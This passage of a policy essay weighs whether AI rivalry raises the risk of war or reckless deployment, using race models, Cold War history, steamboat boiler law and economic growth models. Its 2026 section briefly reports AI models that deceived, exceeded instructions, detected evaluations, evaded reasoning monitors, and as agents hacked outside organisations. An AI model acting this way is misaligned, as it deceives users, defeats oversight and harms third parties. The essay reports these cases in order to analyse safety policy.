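Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. They draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when submarines and hardened missile silos made a surprise attack pointless because enough weapons would survive to retaliate.

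This approach is attractive because it doesn't rely on trust. In the earlier example, good defences keep the chances of the country that is falling behind from collapsing, so it has less reason to fight early. Defences around a leading country's data centres also make an attack on them less likely to succeed. But they don't reduce the rival's fear of what those data centres will produce, and might increase it. It is also hard to plan defences against weapons that nobody has invented yet, and the cost could continue indefinitely, as Eisenhower feared the cost of deterrence would. The strategy seems sensible when combined with restraint, but it would be a poor replacement for it.

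### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released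 after the talks contained that agreement.

A channel for incidents could prevent a war that begins with a misunderstanding, such as one government mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, for much the same reason. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would also give leaders more time to think. Neither measure limits how far one country can get ahead of the other, so the talks have not yet addressed the commitment problem.

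An agreement that did so would need a way to check compliance. Brundage suggests tracking how companies and countries use their most advanced chips, since each chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second and few firms make them. Governments could then restrict the supply of chips to anyone who broke the rules. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often the same software, so inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that requires members to make their military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. This would help governments tell what a rival was doing, but a lead in civilian AI could still become a military lead later.

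### Does unrest at home make leaders readier to fight abroad?

If AI displaces many workers and causes unrest, leaders might start a foreign war to stay in power. Powell shows how this could be rational for a ruling party even when it is bad for the country. Suppose a country holds 65 out of a disputed 100, and whichever party is in power keeps four-fifths (52) and gives the rest (13) to the opposition. Unrest has left the ruling party with a 40 per cent chance of staying in office. If it keeps the peace, it can expect 28.6 (0.4 × 52 + 0.6 × 13).

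A war would destroy a fifth of the wealth, and the country has a 70 per cent chance of winning all that is left. Victory would raise the party's chance of staying in office to 90 per cent, and defeat would leave both the party and the country with nothing. The party can expect about 41 from war. The country as a whole can expect 56, which is less than the 65 it already has. If the party had been 90 per cent sure of staying in office without a war, it could have expected 48 from peace and would not have fought.

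The argument holds only if victory strengthens the government, and leaders know that defeat can destroy it. On 30 March 1982, police in Buenos Aires broke up a large trade-union protest against Argentina's military rulers. Three days later Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and crowds cheered. But the rulers had been planning the invasion for months. When they lost the war in June, the president, General Galtieri, fell from power within days. Russia's defeat by Japan similarly helped bring on the revolution of 1905.

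The evidence on whether insecure leaders start conflicts is mixed. The political scientists Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans reported in 2003 that leaders were less likely to start international crises when they were at greater risk of losing office. In a later book, they argued that only leaders who feared a coup or revolution, rather than electoral defeat, had much to gain from fighting. If that is right, unrest caused by AI would be more dangerous in an unstable dictatorship than in a democracy, where an unpopular government can lose the next election. The studies of how robots and imports changed votes give no reason to think that displaced workers demand foreign wars.

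Domestic politics can also contribute to war by giving leaders a reason to mislead other states. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, needed the support of the Social Democrats, who would not back a war of aggression. Fearon describes how he therefore hid the extent of Germany's support for Austria and pretended to go along with British mediation proposals. As a result, Britain may not have seen the need for a strong warning to Germany until 29 July, by which time it was much harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

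Unrest could also lead to civil war and draw in outside powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, identify four steps on the way to a great-power war: a smaller conflict has to begin, great powers have to join opposite sides, the fighting between them has to escalate, and attempts to calm it have to fail. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is likely to increase the risk of a great-power war by this route, partly because faster weapons leave less time to restrain an ally, but they do not estimate by how much.

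A small drop in the share of dangerous confrontations that diplomats calm can greatly increase the number that end in war. If diplomats now calm nine out of ten and AI cut that to eight, the number that end in war would double. During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposite sides in many civil wars without fighting a major war against each other, partly because their leaders usually had hours or days to decide what to do.

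## Does speed lead to hasty deployment, and would slowing down lower the risk?

Rivalry can be dangerous even without a war if it makes developers careless. A company that expects a competitor to deploy first may shorten its tests, and a government that fears a foreign power may allow it to. Slowing down might reduce this risk, but it also prolongs any danger that the new technology would have ended.

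### A model of a careless race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A team gains 1 from its own success and nothing from a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0, where it is as good as the team's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

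Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is. If both have safety *s*, winning is worth *s* to a team and losing is worth nothing. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which is worth 0.01 × *s*. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Each team therefore keeps lowering its safety until *s* reaches 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. Each can then expect 0.25 from the race. If both had kept to full safety, each could have expected 0.5, but neither could hold the other to it.

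The same formulas give the chance of disaster in other cases:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. A higher maximum capability makes it less likely, because skill then affects the result more than cutting corners does. Information about capabilities mostly raises the risk, since a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind drops its precautions. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a lead of 0.3 at enmity 1 allows a safety level of only 0.3. This is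 a problem for the view that rivals should be able to observe each other's progress, which may prevent wars but could also make a close race more reckless.

Nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that there is one prize, that teams choose their safety once, and that precautions only slow a team down. Later work has changed each of these assumptions. The Anh Han and three co-authors (2020) let teams race over many rounds and copy whatever has worked best. When a team can win quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win, but this harms society only at certain levels of risk. When the race is long, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. In models where teams can buy capability, they spend too much on it and neglect safety, though a team with a large enough head start can still be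 careful. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that customers, courts and regulators also punish companies for unsafe products, so safety can be worth paying for even in a competitive market.

### Steamboats and their boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries allow a partial test of whether competition and fast growth make a technology dangerous. Their high-pressure boilers sometimes burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines records of explosions between 1825 and 1860 with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled.

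Haste caused steamboat explosions, probably more through routine impatience at the docks, where most boilers burst, than through the famous races between captains. Crews kept up steam during stops to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. The trade also grew faster than its supply of skilled engineers, and some engineers had apprenticed for only three months.

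Travel nevertheless became much safer long before any law had an effect. Deaths from explosions fell from 0.60 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.08 in 1851. Builders gradually improved boilers and gauges, and a separate pump that kept working at the dock came into wide use around 1850. But traffic grew so much that deaths still rose, from about 30 in 1825 to about 150 in 1851. A technology can become safer per use and still kill more people each year if its use spreads quickly enough.

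Congress first intervened in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year but set no inspection standard. Inspectors lived on the $5 fees owners paid them, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Langlois and his co-authors found no effect of the law on safety.

The 1852 steamboat law had a large effect on boiler explosions. It set up a government-funded federal inspection service, required a yearly test of each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and gave inspectors the power to license engineers. It also forbade officials to issue papers to passenger boats that did not comply. If the trend before the law had continued, there would have been about 130 explosions on the rivers between 1853 and 1860, but there were 47.

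Claims made at the time were more dramatic. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that no passengers had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months, against more than 500 in the same months of 1852. The writer had helped to get the law passed, and the estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in the whole of 1852. They also imply that without the law there would have been more than four times as many explosions in 1853, but less than twice as many in 1860. The law seems to have brought forward improvements that builders would have made later, which still saved many lives.

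The law did not stop the boats either, and passenger traffic rose by 37 per cent between 1852 and 1860. The Treasury did make mistakes, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes one safety device that the Treasury introduced under the law and that ended in failure. But the contrast between the two laws suggests that a safety rule works when inspectors have a clear test, are not paid by the people they inspect, and have the power to keep a boat at the dock.

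Steamboat explosions were frequent and limited in scale, so engineers and legislators could learn from them. These explosions are poor evidence about the disaster in the race model, which might happen only once.

### Caution and haste in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. The decision is hard to reconcile with the simplest race model, in which a company in a close race keeps cutting its precautions. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold it.

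The delay was also short. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (*AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that the successor showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

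OpenAI had a more serious reason to slow down in 2026, when its AI agents hacked other organisations, including the software platform Hugging Face. TechSpot reports that OpenAI announced it would slow development just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against firms that refused to do so. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company had not said when it would resume its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

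Companies also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival is careless. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This policy follows the logic of the race model. OpenAI has since proposed that leading developers agree on common standards, including on when development should slow or stop. Any team that is careful alone risks losing to less careful rivals, and such an agreement would address that cause of the problem.

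Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. These commitments are voluntary, whereas the steamboat inspectors of 1852 could refuse to certify a boat.

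New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is binding. Developers of the most advanced AI with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company the act covers. A fine that small will not deter a company that expects to gain much more by hurrying, though bad publicity might.

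*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The duties will begin in December 2027 and August 2028 instead of August 2026 and August 2027. The extra time may help firms comply properly, but it delays the safeguards without slowing the technology.

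On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says that they told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They do not think the weaknesses are an immediate threat, but both have brought forward their own switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027.

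The companies handled the discovery carefully, but it still forced others to change faster. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026). Both companies found weaknesses at about the same time, so it would have made little difference if only one had held back. General advice to go slowly is also too crude, because here the safest course was to replace the old technology faster.

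### Danger that builds up and danger in each step

Speed affects two kinds of risk differently. State risk builds up the longer we stay at a given level of technology, as the risk of nuclear war does while the weapons exist. Transition risk comes from the step to a new level, such as switching on the first superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying that step gives researchers more time to make it safe, but leaves people exposed to other risks for longer.

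Suppose, using invented numbers, that a civilisation faces a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction each year until it builds a technology that ends this danger. It can take a hundred years and face a 5 per cent risk of destruction from building the technology, or take fifty years and face a 10 per cent risk because of its haste.

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Years before the step | 100 | 50 |
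| Chance of surviving those years | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Chance of surviving the step | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of surviving both | 86.0% | 85.6% |

The slow path is very slightly safer. The fast path would be safer by more than three percentage points if the yearly danger were 0.2 per cent, and the slow path would be safer by more than two if it were 0.05 per cent.

In this example, waiting one more year on the slow path is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of the step from 5 per cent to just under 4.9 per cent. Even slightly better safety work would therefore justify the delay, though a delay that achieved nothing would be a loss.

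The fast path also looks good only because the new technology ends the old danger. If the yearly danger continued after the step, both civilisations would face it for the whole century, and the fast one would have only an 81.4 per cent chance of surviving. Advocates of speed therefore need a reason to think the world will be safer after the step.

### When does faster growth lower the risk?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a reason why slowing down might not lower the risk. It starts with a model in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Moving through a dangerous period twice as fast then halves the total risk from that period, and stopping is the worst choice in the long run. If technology stopped at a level with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than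 a 1 per cent chance of lasting five thousand.

They note that natural catastrophes are much rarer than this. According to research they cite, the yearly chance that one ends humanity is below one in 870,000, or about one in 8,700 over a century. The argument for hurrying past state risk is therefore almost entirely about man-made dangers, above all nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

They expect a richer society to be safer because it will pay more for safety. A poor country gains a lot from a dangerous but productive technology, but as it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and it has more to lose, so it accepts stricter rules. Risk would then rise and later fall as technology advances, much as pollution has in some countries that grew rich. Faster growth would lead people to insist on safety sooner.

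Whether slowing down lowers transition risk depends on how danger grows with speed. If the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power *z*, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly danger by 2 to the power *z* but halves the time taken, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2 to the power (*z* − 1). If *z* is 1, as in a series of experiments that are equally risky however quickly they follow one another, speed makes no difference. If *z* is 0.5, the total falls by 29 per cent, and if *z* is 2, it doubles. The invented example above, in which twice the speed doubles the risk of the step, has a *z* of about 2.

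Good policy can make speed safer even when *z* is above 1, because some safety measures cover many dangers at once. Testing sewage for new diseases gives a warning however many risky biological experiments are under way, so the testing costs less per experiment when the experiments happen at the same time. Safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself doesn't have this advantage.

In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage from it quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that if danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of progress, the safest rate is no longer as fast as possible, but is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

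### Why the result may not apply to AI

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out three things someone must believe to favour faster AI development on these grounds. The first is that AI will speed up technology of every kind. The second is that danger depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much more than proportionally with the speed of progress. The third is that governments will balance consumption against safety well.

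This argument seems weakest for governments. In the paper's own counterexample, safeguards improve with time but do not speed up when technology does. Suppose that at time *t* danger from technology grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 0.5 while safeguards divide it by (1 + *t*) squared. The total danger over all time is then finite, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If technology speeds up so that its danger grows with the power 1.5, the total danger is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations also run largely on the calendar, and Europe's safety duties have even moved backwards as AI has advanced.

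Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model, objected to an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* for another reason. He argued that states may build dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, however rich they are. Wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety, but a frightened government may believe that the weapons keep it safe. This objection is strong for AI, since some of the pressure to hurry comes from rivalry between the United States and China.

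The argument for faster development, even if correct, does not support careless use of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who argue against slowing technology across the board, say their argument has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the deployment of AI, or on whether to slow especially dangerous kinds of AI.

### The case for waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the best-developed economic case for slow adoption. In its model, a new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come, so waiting has value.

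In their example, the technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and any harm appears after 20 years on average. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance falls to 8.4 per cent, and after 40 years to 3.3 per cent. If harm appeared, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to give it up, and the damage each year would be between one and five times what they produce. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others over about 40 years.

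In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more powerful technology should spread even more slowly. Full adoption should take almost 60 years if the technology raises the economy's growth rate from 2 to 3.8 per cent, compared with 40 years if it raises it to 2.6 per cent. Stronger abilities do more harm when people misuse them, and the long-run benefits of such fast growth are so large that a short wait sacrifices relatively little of them. Firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI that fills its site with disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology at first from the industries where it could do most harm and letting other industries choose whether to adopt it.

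The forty-year figure depends heavily on the assumed numbers, as they acknowledge. They also assume that people learn just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If regulators learn mainly from watching it in use, delaying adoption also delays their learning, and faster adoption may be better, especially where users can reverse it.

The history of steamboats gives some support to both sides. Engineers learned a lot from explosions that killed and injured passengers. But between 1831 and 1836, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia learned a good deal without putting passengers at risk, by deliberately bursting test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that boilers exploded because water turned into hydrogen. Few people on the rivers heard of the results until the government published long extracts in 1849. A delay does little good unless people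 use it to run tests and share the results. Tests may also reveal less about AI than they did about boilers, since a model that detects a test may behave differently in use.

### What delay costs

A delay also postpones the benefits. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 3.8 per cent a year. If it arrived ten years late, incomes in every later year would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay. If AI speeds up medicine, a delay would also lead to deaths that earlier cures could have prevented.

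How much extinction risk such gains could justify depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion. When it is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner with a value above 1 should accept very little risk of extinction, however fast AI would make the economy grow. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and more still when growth is faster. Many economists use values above 1, so higher incomes alone are a weak argument for rushing deployment despite the danger. Longer lives are a better argument, because they do not lose their value in the same way.

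Rivals who do not slow down are a greater obstacle to delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading developer is three months ahead and pauses for a year. A rival overtakes it after three months, so the world gains only three months. If the risk of disaster is 5 per cent with the leader and 8 per cent with the rival, the pause makes everyone less safe. The leader could still use its three-month lead to take precautions without being overtaken, which is the best strategy in the race model for a team that knows it is ahead.

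Competition between states also raises the worry of who would hold power afterwards. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article in favour of speed, reports Aschenbrenner's concern that China might develop superintelligence first and the fear that a worldwide tyranny could then last for ever. That is a reason to want democracies to stay ahead, but it does not show that they have to abandon their precautions to do so. A Chinese official who fears American domination could also use the same argument to justify hurrying.

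Cunningham and colleagues think that politics and regulation could substantially slow the deployment of AI even if AI began to accelerate its own improvement. Slow deployment could leave governments with powerful systems that few people outside the laboratories understand.

Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal to restrict a technology's use in dangerous industries is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's support for faster invention in general. Delaying use only in dangerous industries also gives up fewer benefits than a general delay, and a single country can do this in its own hospitals or power grid without waiting for its rivals. But it would not prevent a laboratory accident during development, where only an agreement among the leading developers would help.

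### Does public anger make governments more careful?

Congress acted on steamboat safety only after disasters. An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830 led it to pay for research, one on the *Moselle* led to the law of 1838, and a run of explosions preceded the law of 1852. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought that the shock of individual disasters moved legislators more than any calculation of the risk. The risk per mile travelled had been falling all along. Public anger therefore led to caution, but it came late, and the first law was almost useless.

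OpenAI slowed down little more than a week after Sanders's threat, but the company also had to account for its agents' hacking, so the timing is weak evidence that political pressure mattered. Local opposition to data centres has had a clearer effect.

The British government put down the machine-breakers to protect the country's trade, and governments racing to develop AI have a similar motive. A government facing displaced workers at home and a rival abroad may well offer the workers money, or repress them, and continue deploying AI.

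Governments can act on safety accidents more easily than on job losses, because accidents have identifiable victims and a rule can often prevent the next one without the country giving up the technology. The machines that eliminate jobs also make a country richer or stronger. Public anger is therefore more likely to make governments cautious about how companies use AI at home than about how fast their country develops it. It could speed up development if leaders believe that only rapid growth will pay for the compensation voters demand.
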